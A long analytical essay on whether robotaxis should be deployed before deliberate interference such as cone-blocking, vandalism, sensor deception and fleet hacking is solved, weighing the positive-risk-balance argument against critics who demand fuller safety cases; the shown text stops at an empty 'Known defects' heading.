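# The safety case for deploying autonomous vehicles before deliberate interference is solved

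## What a safety case is and what counts as deliberate interference

Robotaxis are taxis that drive themselves, with no human driver on watch. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a robotaxi service in Denver in September 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that, according to police, one man has since stopped his Toyota in front of Waymo's cars about thirty times, blocked them with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. A human taxi driver would get out, move the cones and leave, but the Waymo stays where it is, sometimes even after the man has gone.

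*Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a video that the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel posted in July 2023, in which one cone on the bonnet disabled a driverless car. The weakness was therefore publicly known when Waymo put its cars on Denver's streets three years later, which Colorado law allowed. What did the company need to show, and to whom, to justify deploying them?

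The number of cars this question applies to is growing fast. The Taiwanese market analysis *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports nearly 6,000 robotaxis in 14 American cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese cities as of October 2026. Estimates for 2025 differ. The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 in the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), while the research firm Berg Insight put the worldwide fleet at 6,500 at the end of the year, according to ITWeb's *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*. Part of the gap may come from how each counts cars that still carry a safety driver. By either estimate, the fleet has grown by more than half.

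Waymo alone gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars there drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so a stranger who stops one will often be stopping an empty car. Services also run outside the two big markets. Baidu's fully driverless cars joined the Uber app in Dubai in August 2026 (Leggett, 2026, *Uber launches Baidu's fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai*), and the Chinese firm Pony.ai has run a commercial service in Zagreb since April.

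### The driving system and its limits

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions, with no human driver monitoring them. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the surroundings. Software then identifies objects, predicts where they will move and plans a path between them. The passenger chooses the destination, and the ADS makes all the driving decisions on the way, such as how hard to brake and how long to wait behind a stopped lorry. Staff elsewhere may provide remote assistance, giving the vehicle information or guidance while it still drives itself. For example, they can tell it that a lane is closed, but they cannot physically clear the road.

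Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its makers designed it to drive. The border of the service area is its most visible limit, and operators move it often. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Limits on speed and weather are just as strict. None of these conditions concerns the intentions of people nearby, so a dry street at noon is still inside the ODD when someone sets out to block the car with cones.

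When the vehicle cannot continue, it enters a fallback condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. According to drafting notes for the UN's 2026 rules for automated driving, published by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, this is expected to be a full stop with the parking brake on and perhaps the hazard lights. Examples in the notes range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or finding the nearest parking space. The rules specify when a car must reach such a state, but the manufacturer decides how it gets there. Older standards use the term "minimal risk condition", while the UN rules use "mitigated risk condition". The newer term is more accurate because a car stopped in a live lane is in less danger than one moving blind, but not in the least danger possible.

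### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the idea to 1980s British rules for hazardous chemical sites and divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects the two.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car, at up to 30 mph on city streets, will stop before it hits a traffic cone in its lane. Its evidence is a log of 400 test-track runs, in all of which the car stopped before the cone. Its argument is that the car should also stop on city streets, because the engineers chose cones, lighting and speeds that cover what the car meets within its ODD, and the cars on the street run the same software as the cars on the track.

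A test has a procedure and a pass mark, and 400 successful runs out of 400 is a pass. A safety case also requires the manufacturer to explain why the test log supports the claim that the car will stop, which lets an outsider object. The outsider might ask whether any run included a cone lying on its side or half buried in snow, or whether an update has changed the software since. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the car will always stop. A car that hits one cone in every 134 on average would still get through 400 runs without a hit about one time in twenty. The manufacturer therefore has to claim that the car will stop at least a stated proportion of the time, and somebody has to decide whether that is often enough.

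The Denver cars would do well on this test, because they stop for cones. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats a cone as a sign of road works that it must not pass. The trap depends on that caution. A trial of cone detection would not reveal the problem, because the detection works. A safety case can reveal it by including a further claim, that a car someone has deliberately boxed in puts no one at unreasonable risk. A reader can then check whether any evidence supports that claim.

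UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, takes this approach. "We're standardizing the safety case," its lead technical contributor, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Most of its 281 pages are prompts for things a manufacturer may have forgotten, such as lightning striking a moving car, or black tyre tread on fresh black tarmac. Manufacturers receive no certificate for complying, and the independent assessor may be an employee of the company, which is a real weakness because a safety case is only as reliable as the person checking it for flaws. Japan's representative told the UN's vehicle forum in March 2026 that the UN's draft rules also rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict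 pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A safety case can be badly written, or a sound one can become outdated. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, find the car industry prone to "wrapping up", in which engineers finish the design, collect the documents that the standards demand and only then write an argument to fit the available evidence. To keep a case current, Wagner and Carlan want manufacturers to attach measurable indicators to its claims, so that events on the road can show a claim to be false. They would also have a manufacturer ground the fleet if necessary while it repairs the system or the argument. By that standard, a video of a disabled car is also evidence that belongs in the safety case.

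No safety case reduces risk to zero. The risk that remains after all protective measures are in place is the residual risk, and the manufacturer has to show that it is not unreasonable, meaning unacceptable in its context under current social values. Most vehicle safety standards use that threshold but leave open who applies it. Loba and colleagues equate a reasonable level of risk with one that society accepts. Wagner and Carlan also ask for criteria in line with society's expectations, but one of their footnotes makes the meaning of "unreasonable" depend on the organisation's own appetite for risk, which would let a company set its own threshold.

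Some people use a different standard, the positive risk balance, under which automated driving should cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. A fleet could meet this standard and still pose an unreasonable risk. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 people in a year, and the fleet that replaces them injures 30, five of those in attacks that a human driver would have escaped. The balance is positive, but two people who accept all the numbers can still disagree about whether the five injuries reflect an unreasonable risk. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft UN rules include both kinds of standard, requiring freedom from unreasonable risk and driving at least as good as that of a competent and careful human.

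### Five kinds of interference

Deliberate interference is any act meant to stop, mislead, damage or misuse a vehicle, whether or not it involves hacking. It doesn't have to be malicious. Safe Street Rebel, for example, interfered with robotaxis to campaign against the expansion of their services. A police officer who raises a hand to stop a car is directing traffic, which doesn't count as interference. The kinds of interference differ most in what a person needs to carry them out and in how many cars one act can affect.

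| Kind | Access | Skill and money | Reach of one act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Beside the car or in its path | None; a cone or one's own body | One car, and the traffic behind it |
| Sensor deception | Line of sight to the sensors, or to a sign they will read | From a few stickers to laser equipment and expert knowledge | One car for a laser; every passing car for a sign |
| Violence against the car or its occupants | Arm's reach, or another vehicle | None | One car, though a person can repeat it quickly |
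| Intrusion into vehicle or fleet computers | A network connection or a port in the car | High skill, often months of work | Possibly the whole fleet |
| Abuse of the service | An account and a phone | Little skill; fares or cancellation fees | One car for a bad passenger, dozens for coordinated bookings |

Obstruction keeps the vehicle from moving, and sensor deception changes what the vehicle perceives. Cones can look like either. The cones in Denver are real and the car detects them correctly, so this is obstruction, even though they suggest road works that do not exist. A false laser return is sensor deception because it adds an object to the lidar's data that isn't on the street. One act can also belong to several kinds. Prosecutors in San Francisco allege that a man threw himself onto the bonnet of a Waymo and put a cone on its sensors, and that weeks later he caved in the windscreen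 of another with a passenger inside, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*.

Attacking a car takes no more skill than obstructing one, and one person can attack many. Dodds reported in *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis* that Waymo had sued a San Francisco resident for allegedly slashing the tyres of 19 of its cars in three days. The defendant had pleaded not guilty to criminal charges over the same events. Crowds are more dangerous. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people smashed the windscreens of several Waymos and set cars on fire. Fortune (2025) reported no injuries to riders or staff, but the police warned bystanders about toxic gas from the burning batteries.

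Intrusion is the hardest kind of interference to carry out, but it can affect the most vehicles, because the cars in a fleet share software and connect to the same servers. The standard example involves an ordinary human-driven car. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away through its mobile connection, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

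Interference that takes few resources usually affects one car, and only interference that takes far more affects many, but abuse of the service is an exception. Fifty people with phones could send fifty cars to the same dead-end street without knowing anything about cars. Most abuse is smaller. *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that in July 2026 police in San Mateo, California, detained two teenagers who had been firing gel beads from the back of a Waymo, after the company stopped the car and called the police. The car was working properly, and the people in danger were outside it.

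### Accident, misuse and attack

BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* (2021) describes how a Waymo blocked a road in Arizona that year because it could not cope with cones that closed a lane. This was an accident, since whoever set out the cones only meant to close the lane. Careless misuse is closer to deliberate interference. A passenger who walks off and leaves the door open has done something wrong and may strand the car, but without meaning to. In an attack, somebody chooses cones because they stop the car.

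A car's cameras can't distinguish a cone placed to trap it from any other cone, so a manufacturer can rarely fix the car's response to the attack without also changing how it responds when nobody is interfering. A car more willing to drive past cones would be harder to trap, but it would also be more likely to repeat what happened in Denver in September 2026, when an empty Waymo drove past barricades into a farmers' market as the vendors were setting up (Attack of the Fanboy, *What happened when a driverless Waymo drove into a Denver farmers market?*, 2026). The car hit nobody.

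The distinction matters most for the evidence in a safety case. Road works occur at a fairly steady rate, which a manufacturer can estimate from the miles its own vehicles have driven. The rate of attacks depends on what people choose to do. One man accounts for all thirty or so of the Denver incidents, and the rate there could drop to nothing if he lost interest or multiply if others copied him. An adversarial edge case is a rare and awkward driving situation that someone creates on purpose and that the system does not yet handle. It stays rare only as long as few people choose to create it. Unlike a road crew, an attacker may also respond to a software update by looking for a new way to defeat the system, so a fix may not last.

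Sorting real incidents into these categories takes some guesswork. A person standing in front of a robotaxi may be blocking it on purpose or reading a phone, and the car's footage will not always show which. Counts of attacks therefore depend on how the operator labels doubtful cases.

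## The case for deploying on the overall safety record

Some people would deploy autonomous vehicles without waiting for a better count of attacks. They argue that a car that injures fewer people overall than human drivers do should be deployed even if some attacks still defeat it, because human drivers keep injuring people during every month of delay.

Road crashes killed 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, more than 100 a day, according to a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Waymos save lives. So why are some people still skeptical?* (2026). The piece also cites figures showing that up to March 2026 Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same roads. This benefit is hard to see because people spared by a safer car never learn of it, while a robotaxi with a cone on its bonnet ends up in a video. On this view, a regulator who keeps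 the cars off the road until they can cope with cones is choosing the option in which more people get hurt.

Noah Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) discusses the same argument as an objection to research on the ethics of automated cars. The objection is that anything that slows automation indirectly harms the people who die in the meantime. Goodall defends the research but calls this perhaps the strongest argument against it.

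Supporters of this view want to deploy only some autonomous vehicles. In *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, Second Thoughts would limit the rollout to proven vehicles. It concedes that Waymo's cars were not yet ready for snow and that millions of workers could lose their jobs, but maintains that "none of this can excuse delay." Supporters can also want manufacturers to fix the known weaknesses, and object only to delaying deployment until that happens.

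### The German rule

This view rests on the positive risk balance, which gained much of its standing from the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired the commission, and the transport minister appointed its fourteen members. They included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the motorists' club ADAC and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

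The Commission wrote that the state may license automated driving only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If the balance is fundamentally positive, it held, residual risks that technology cannot avoid are no reason to refuse a licence. It also accepted that introducing such systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" where they can limit existing harm. A minister who delayed a safer car would then have to justify the delay.

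These rules support the view less strongly than its supporters sometimes claim. The Commission required a positive balance but did not promise a licence to every car that achieves one. It also excused only unavoidable risks. A laser attack that no one yet knows how to stop may count as unavoidable, but a weakness that the manufacturer could fix with another year's work does not.

The Commission also wrote a separate rule about attacks, under which automated driving is justifiable only to the extent that conceivable attacks do not do enough harm to "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". A man with cones and eggs probably wouldn't do that much harm, but someone who took control of a whole fleet might. Elsewhere the Commission explicitly assumed that outside attacks are rare, and accepted that road traffic would become more susceptible to system failure "as long as the risks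 are deemed to be low".

Phil Koopman and Michael Wagner, in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), note that people typically state the balance as a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven vehicles. They would also count injuries and compare driving in the same conditions, so that a car that drives only on city streets has to be safer than human drivers on city streets. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), the drafters of ISO 5083, an international standard for automated driving, set out to build on the Commission's recommendations.

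German regulation is stricter about obstruction and requires operators to remove a car from the road immediately if its fallback condition endangers or holds up traffic. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that the rule, taken literally, would prohibit automated vehicles altogether, since some residual risk is inevitable. An operator would break it whenever someone boxed in a car with cones.

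### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known attempt to count the lives at stake, *The Enemy of Good*, in November 2017. They compared a policy that lets people buy automated cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They tested each policy in 500 possible futures, which differed in how fast the cars spread and improved, how much people drove and how much safer ordinary cars became.

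Over 30 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than either of the stricter policies in every future, and in many futures it saved over half a million more. Over 15 years, it saved more lives in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one pair of futures in detail.

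| | Introduce early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| 80% of American miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Little of the gain comes from the cars' first years. If automated cars 10% safer than human drivers had driven a tenth of all American miles in 2016, when more than 37,000 people died on the roads, they would have prevented about 370 of those deaths. The 1.1 million depends on the cars later spreading and, in this scenario, becoming about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. RAND argues for starting early because cars improve by driving, so a large fleet would improve faster than a small one with safety drivers.

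Waiting did about as well only in futures where the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. They still did not recommend the 10% policy outright, suggesting that a middle ground might save the most lives because the public might not accept cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics company working on automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

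Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and the driverless cars that did arrive are taxis owned by companies. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its service in 10 American cities by early 2026. Driverless cars have spread far more slowly than in RAND's early scenario, but they also seem to be much more than 10% safer than human drivers. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars became more than 90% safer with a fleet of a few thousand, at least on the mapped city streets where they drive, which is close to the case that Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

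Each mile that a robotaxi takes over from a human driver prevents more harm than RAND assumed, so delay does more harm per mile. This strengthens the argument for deploying now. But the argument's other claim, that cars can become very safe only after mass deployment, looks weaker. It looks weaker still for attacks, because a cone disabled a robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023 and cones were still trapping them in Denver in 2026, after three more years of driving and with a much larger fleet.

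RAND's model could not have shown this. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists inputs such as traffic growth, the spread of autonomous vehicles, and their safety at first and over time, but none for attacks. A user could represent attacks by entering a lower safety figure, but that would treat them as a hazard that, like bad weather, does not get worse because more autonomous vehicles are on the road.

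### Why fool the network when you can remove the sign?

People who would deploy now have a further answer to the worry about attacks, at least those on the car's software. Researchers have published many adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. A typical one is a stop sign altered so that a car's software misidentifies it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether an attacker would bother to use such inputs. Four of the five researchers worked at Google, Waymo's sister company.

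Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all of them assumed an attacker who is given an ordinary image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that no human could detect. Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Knocking the sign down works in any light and from any angle, and it needs none of the expertise required to make a subtle adversarial sign, which may not work on the system in the car.

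Cars also have to cope with missing signs when nobody has interfered, because wind blows signs over and some junctions never had the sign they needed. A manufacturer therefore already has to build a car that stays safe when it fails to detect a stop sign, and such a car should also stay safe in many attacks. Waymo's cars drive only on streets that the company has mapped in advance, so if the map records a stop sign, the car can still use that record after someone has pulled the sign down.

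Attackers have easier methods than adversarial stickers, which is a good reason not to delay deployment over stickers in particular, but gives little reason to expect few attacks overall. Gilmer and colleagues were advising researchers on which attacks to study, and their comparison of a hard attack with an easy one does not show how many people will carry out either. If anything, easy methods should worry a manufacturer more, because more people can use them. The easiest, putting a cone on the bonnet, would hardly delay a human driver.

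Gilmer and colleagues also accept that a subtle attack can go undetected for longer. A sticker that misleads only software may stay up for weeks, while any passer-by can see that a sign is down and report it, although in practice passers-by help less than one would hope.

### Sabotage of human drivers

Three 18-year-old men died near Tampa, Florida, shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, when their car drove through a junction without stopping and a lorry hit it. Investigators found the stop sign lying beside the road. At least 11 people testified that they had seen it down during the day before the crash and had not reported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997). The county's public works engineer estimated that a quarter of the area's road signs were eventually lost to vandalism, theft or collisions.

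Police charged three young housemates who admitted stealing about twenty signs nearby but denied touching that one. A jury convicted them of manslaughter in 1997, and the judge sentenced each to 30 years, suspended after 15. In *Miller v. State* (2001), the Florida District Court of Appeal overturned the manslaughter convictions, partly because the prosecutor had overstated the only testimony that placed the thefts on the night before the crash. The witness had said "I believe they said the day before", but the prosecutor told the jury the witness was "relatively certain". Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001, and the three did community service for the thefts, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. It is still not clear that anyone took the sign down on purpose. One witness had seen a lorry reversing towards it the day before the crash.

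Nobody concluded from the case that people should stop driving until stop signs could not be stolen. Courts punish the person responsible, and the punishment depends heavily on the consequences. In Wisconsin in 2023, a court fined a man $250 after police found more than a dozen stolen signs in a car, according to FOX6 News' *Pleasant Prairie stolen street signs; court orders $250 fine* (2023). In Colorado in 2025, a court sentenced Joseph Koenig to life without parole, plus 60 years, for killing the driver Alexa Bartell with a rock that came from a passing vehicle and went through her windscreen, according to CPR News' *Third defendant in Jefferson County rock-throwing death sentenced to life in prison* (2025). People also throw things from bridges, but car makers do not have to armour every windscreen.

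Supporters of deployment ask why society should demand more of robotaxis than of human drivers. Criminal law may even work better for robotaxis. The Tampa investigators had no fingerprints and no eyewitness, whereas a robotaxi films anyone who approaches it. Prosecutors in San Francisco have already charged people over attacks on Waymo's cars.

The comparison with human drivers is fair for sabotage that would defeat any driver, such as a rock thrown from a bridge, but weaker for attacks that work only because nobody is at the wheel. The cones in Denver would not have stopped a human driver, so robotaxis add a risk that ordinary traffic did not have. Criminal law also acts slowly and after the event, as the months of incidents in Denver show. People caught on camera are far easier to prosecute than someone who breaks into a fleet's computers from another country, an attack that has no close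 equivalent among human drivers.

### How many attacks can the balance absorb?

Whether this view requires attacks to stay rare depends on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. Suppose human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over a certain distance. A fleet with Waymo's reported record would injure about six, so attackers could injure another 93 and the total would still be lower than with human drivers. A fleet that is only 10% safer, as in RAND's permissive policy, would injure 90, and ten victims of attacks would cancel the benefit. RAND's policy therefore needs attacks to stay rare, while the case for a car like Waymo's only needs them to injure far fewer people than human drivers' crashes do.

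One large attack could still change the result, especially for deaths. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so 36,640 deaths come to roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have killed two or three people over the 220 million miles that Waymo had driven by March 2026. This figure is rough because the national rate also covers country roads, which are deadlier per mile than city streets, and motorways, which are safer. Still, the saving in lives so far is small enough that a single attack on the fleet that killed three people could cancel it. The saving grows as the fleet drives more, but a larger fleet also has more cars that an intruder could reach at once.

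The answer also depends on which injuries are counted. The Waymo comparison in the Los Angeles Times piece counts every crash regardless of fault, so it would include a crash that an attacker caused. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a proposed method for showing that an automated system reduces risk on average, leaves out collisions that stem from other road users' misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. That is reasonable for judging an engineer's work, since no software can stop a drunk driver from ramming a parked car. But an attack is also misconduct, so the method would exclude collisions caused by attacks that the system cannot yet prevent. A positive balance calculated that way therefore can't show that the cars' benefits outweigh the harm from those attacks.

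### Who carries the added risk?

Total injuries can also fall while one group becomes less safe. Suppose that with human taxi drivers, 10 pedestrians and 10 passengers in a city would be injured in a year, including in attacks. Robotaxis replace those drivers and injure one pedestrian and three passengers in crashes, while attackers injure nine more passengers whose cars could not drive away. Injuries fall from 20 to 13, a positive balance, but passenger injuries rise from 10 to 12.

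Goodall cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's objection that a fall in total deaths may still be unethical if one group becomes safer at another's expense. The German Commission reasoned similarly about how to program cars for unavoidable crashes. It thought that programming to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally, and compared this with compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest because nobody knows beforehand whom it will harm. In the taxi example, people know beforehand that the extra injuries will all fall on passengers.

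Consent makes some difference, because passengers who know the risk can take another taxi, while a driver stuck behind a trapped robotaxi or a patient in an ambulance on the same street never agreed to it. Under the Commission's rule, people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which would protect bystanders more strictly than passengers.

Supporters of deployment can meet this objection by requiring a positive balance for each group as well as in total. Koopman and Wagner already ask whether a car puts vulnerable road users at greater risk. The evidence for pedestrians is encouraging, since the Los Angeles Times piece reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving them, but much of the evidence for passengers is missing. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026), Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing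 company Lyft, distinguish preventing crashes from keeping riders safe. A crash rate doesn't include incidents such as a stranger threatening a passenger through the window of a stationary car.

People also fear some dangers more than the statistics justify. Goodall notes, for example, that people fear nuclear meltdown more than traffic deaths, and suggests that society may refuse a net gain in safety if it comes with a particularly frightening risk. Someone who counts only lives might call this irrational, but must still consider its effects. Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against a crash by even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, "potentially the greatest loss of life over time".

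Permission to operate is fragile even without a frightening attack. The New Republic reports in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, let Waymo's testing permit expire, and that Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis elsewhere in the state. If an attack could keep safer cars off the road for years, the calculation should include the lives lost in those years. Even someone who judges the cars strictly on their overall record therefore has a reason to fix the most alarming weaknesses before the fleet grows, including those that have not yet hurt anyone.

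## The case for asking more than a good overall record

Some critics accept that robotaxis may injure fewer people than human drivers do, but think this is not enough to justify deploying them. One group would allow deployment while attacks remain unsolved if the manufacturer's safety case names deliberate interference as a hazard, describes its possible consequences and argues why the remaining risk is acceptable. Another group would withhold or limit the service until the cars can handle interference. In Denver, the first group would want a written argument about the cones, while the second would want cars that can handle them.

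### What an average hides

Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) gives the fullest criticism of relying on averages. Koopman is the engineer who led the technical work on UL 4600, and William Widen teaches law at the University of Miami. They regard a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They argue that a car should also follow the industry's own safety standards, almost never drive negligently, avoid moving risk onto vulnerable groups and have no single behaviour that is unreasonably dangerous. They also want manufacturers to address ethical questions, such as who answers for a crash.

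Total harm can fall while one group becomes less safe, and the total can hide a pattern in how people get hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. Few people would call that fleet safe enough. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls such a pattern a "risk hot spot" and admits that his examples are deliberately extreme.

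Real hot spots are milder. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis got in its way, and 11 of them were around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district that has one of the country's highest numbers of emergency calls. Nobody could show that any of the 74 had harmed a person. But the people at risk were residents waiting for an ambulance or a fire engine, who had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi.

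Koopman and Widen also object to exposing today's road users to extra risk so that tomorrow's will be safer. This weakens RAND's argument for early deployment less than it might seem, because the cars in RAND's scenario are already 10% safer than human drivers when they go on sale, so today's road users would benefit too. The objection does apply to attacks, because a passenger trapped by attackers in 2026 bears a risk that human taxi drivers largely protect their passengers from, while the company learns how to protect passengers in 2030.

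An average can also hide a part of the system that makes things worse. Suppose a manufacturer fits automatic emergency braking to its new cars, which prevents many crashes, and then adds self-driving software that causes some. The cars are still safer than the older human-driven fleet, so the software looks safe even though it made them less safe. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Good ordinary driving can hide a weakness to attack in the same way. If the cars get better at avoiding pedestrians every year, total injuries can keep falling while injuries from attacks rise.

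Sometimes the regulator can't even calculate an average collision rate per mile. San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA, 2025) noticed that under California's draft rules, companies would report their collisions over the past 12 months but their miles over the whole life of the previous permit, so dividing one by the other would not give a valid rate.

### One weakness in every car

Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but all the cars in a robotaxi fleet share the same driving system. Koopman and Widen point out that the whole fleet can therefore learn from one car's error, but that one fault, such as a bad software update or an overloaded phone network, can also affect hundreds of cars at once.

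An average can hide the risk that many cars stop at once. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping in traffic on any given day. If the stops are independent, one car stops on an average day, and ten or more stop on the same day about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose the cars share a weakness, and somebody exploits it on one day in 1,000. All 1,000 cars then stop together about every three years. Both cases average one stopped car a day, but only in the second do enough cars stop together to block a whole city.

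Past miles therefore support a forecast only if failures are independent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise manufacturers not to assume this, even about the components inside one car, and to measure how far failures coincide. An attacker has good reason to look for failures that coincide.

### Counting a trapped car as a loss

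Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard on electronic and software faults, only physical injury counts as harm and every hazard comes from a malfunction. By these definitions, the Denver incident was not hazardous, because the cars detected the cones, stopped as their designers intended and injured nobody. An engineer who followed the standard strictly would have nothing about the incident to put in the safety case. A companion standard, ISO 21448, also covers hazards that come from incomplete requirements and technical limits, but it still concentrates on crashes.

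Koopman and Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), propose broader definitions of loss and risk. They count any adverse outcome as a loss, whoever is to blame. This includes damage to property or to the vehicle itself, and wider harm to society, so the eggs and the blocked street in Denver would both count. Their definition of risk covers patterns of losses as well as single events, and a severe enough consequence can outweigh its low probability.

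They also count a car as acceptably safe if it meets a set of constraints, rather than if it minimises total harm. These constraints come from the people its failures could affect. One of their examples is a rule that a robotaxi must leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whatever chance of a collision the software calculates. Another is to avoid sending cars down a road where a robotaxi is already stuck. That rule would greatly reduce obstruction, because a person with one cone could then strand one car but not a queue behind it.

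UL 4600's definition of a safety case, like most, ties it to a stated setting. Koopman and Widen remove the setting from the definition. Under the usual definition, a manufacturer could describe its operational design domain as streets where nobody interferes, and then present a complete safety case that never mentions cones. Koopman and Widen's version requires the manufacturer to show that the car remains acceptably safe when the street doesn't match that description. They leave open how their terms should fit with those of computer security, a question that Robin Bloomfield and others at Adelard, a London firm that works on safety cases, had taken up a decade earlier.

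### Security as part of safety

Engineers traditionally treated safety, which deals with accidents, and security, which deals with attackers, as separate disciplines. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, thought this was becoming untenable and subtitled their paper "If it's not secure, it's not safe". They take an existing structured safety case and examine how security affects it. NPSA's *Security-informed safety*, guidance from the British government's protective security authority, repeats the slogan and calls a safety case that leaves out security "incomplete and unconvincing".

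Suppose an operator claims that a remote assistant will answer any stuck car within a minute. Its evidence is a year of logs in which no more than ten cars ever called at the same time. That may be enough evidence for accidents, but fifty people with traffic cones could make fifty cars call at once, and the logs, though accurate, don't cover that case. The operator can hire more assistants or limit the size of the fleet. It can also lower its claim and argue that a longer wait during an attack is acceptable because the passengers can get out, if that is true.

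Bloomfield and others applied this approach to self-driving cars in a 2020 report. They recommend that the case for deploying a car cover whether people can trust it both on the first day and as threats evolve. They say manufacturers should analyse hazards with attackers in mind during development, then repeat the analysis periodically, whenever they update a safety-related component, and whenever they learn of a new threat or vulnerability. The July 2023 video of the disabled robotaxi would have been a reason to repeat it. By the time Waymo opened in Denver, an assessor could have expected to find either a fix or a reasoned argument for accepting the remaining risk.

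Repeating the analysis matters because attackers learn from one another. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) describes attackers becoming more sophisticated while simple attacks become commodities that anyone can obtain. The cone attack became a commodity as soon as the video appeared, because viewers could copy it without having to discover the weakness themselves. Evidence about braking stays valid until the car or the street changes, but a year without laser attacks shows little about the year after somebody starts selling a cheap kit.

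The method is still immature. In 2020 Bloomfield and his co-workers called safety cases that include security "still novel" and noted that many of the decisions in them depend on expert judgement. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, still found little advice on how to combine safety and security arguments, and offered its own framework. The literature also grew out of cyber security. Asking who could make a claim false on purpose works as well for someone with a traffic cone as for a hacker, but a manufacturer that tries it will find few finished examples to copy.

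### Known defects

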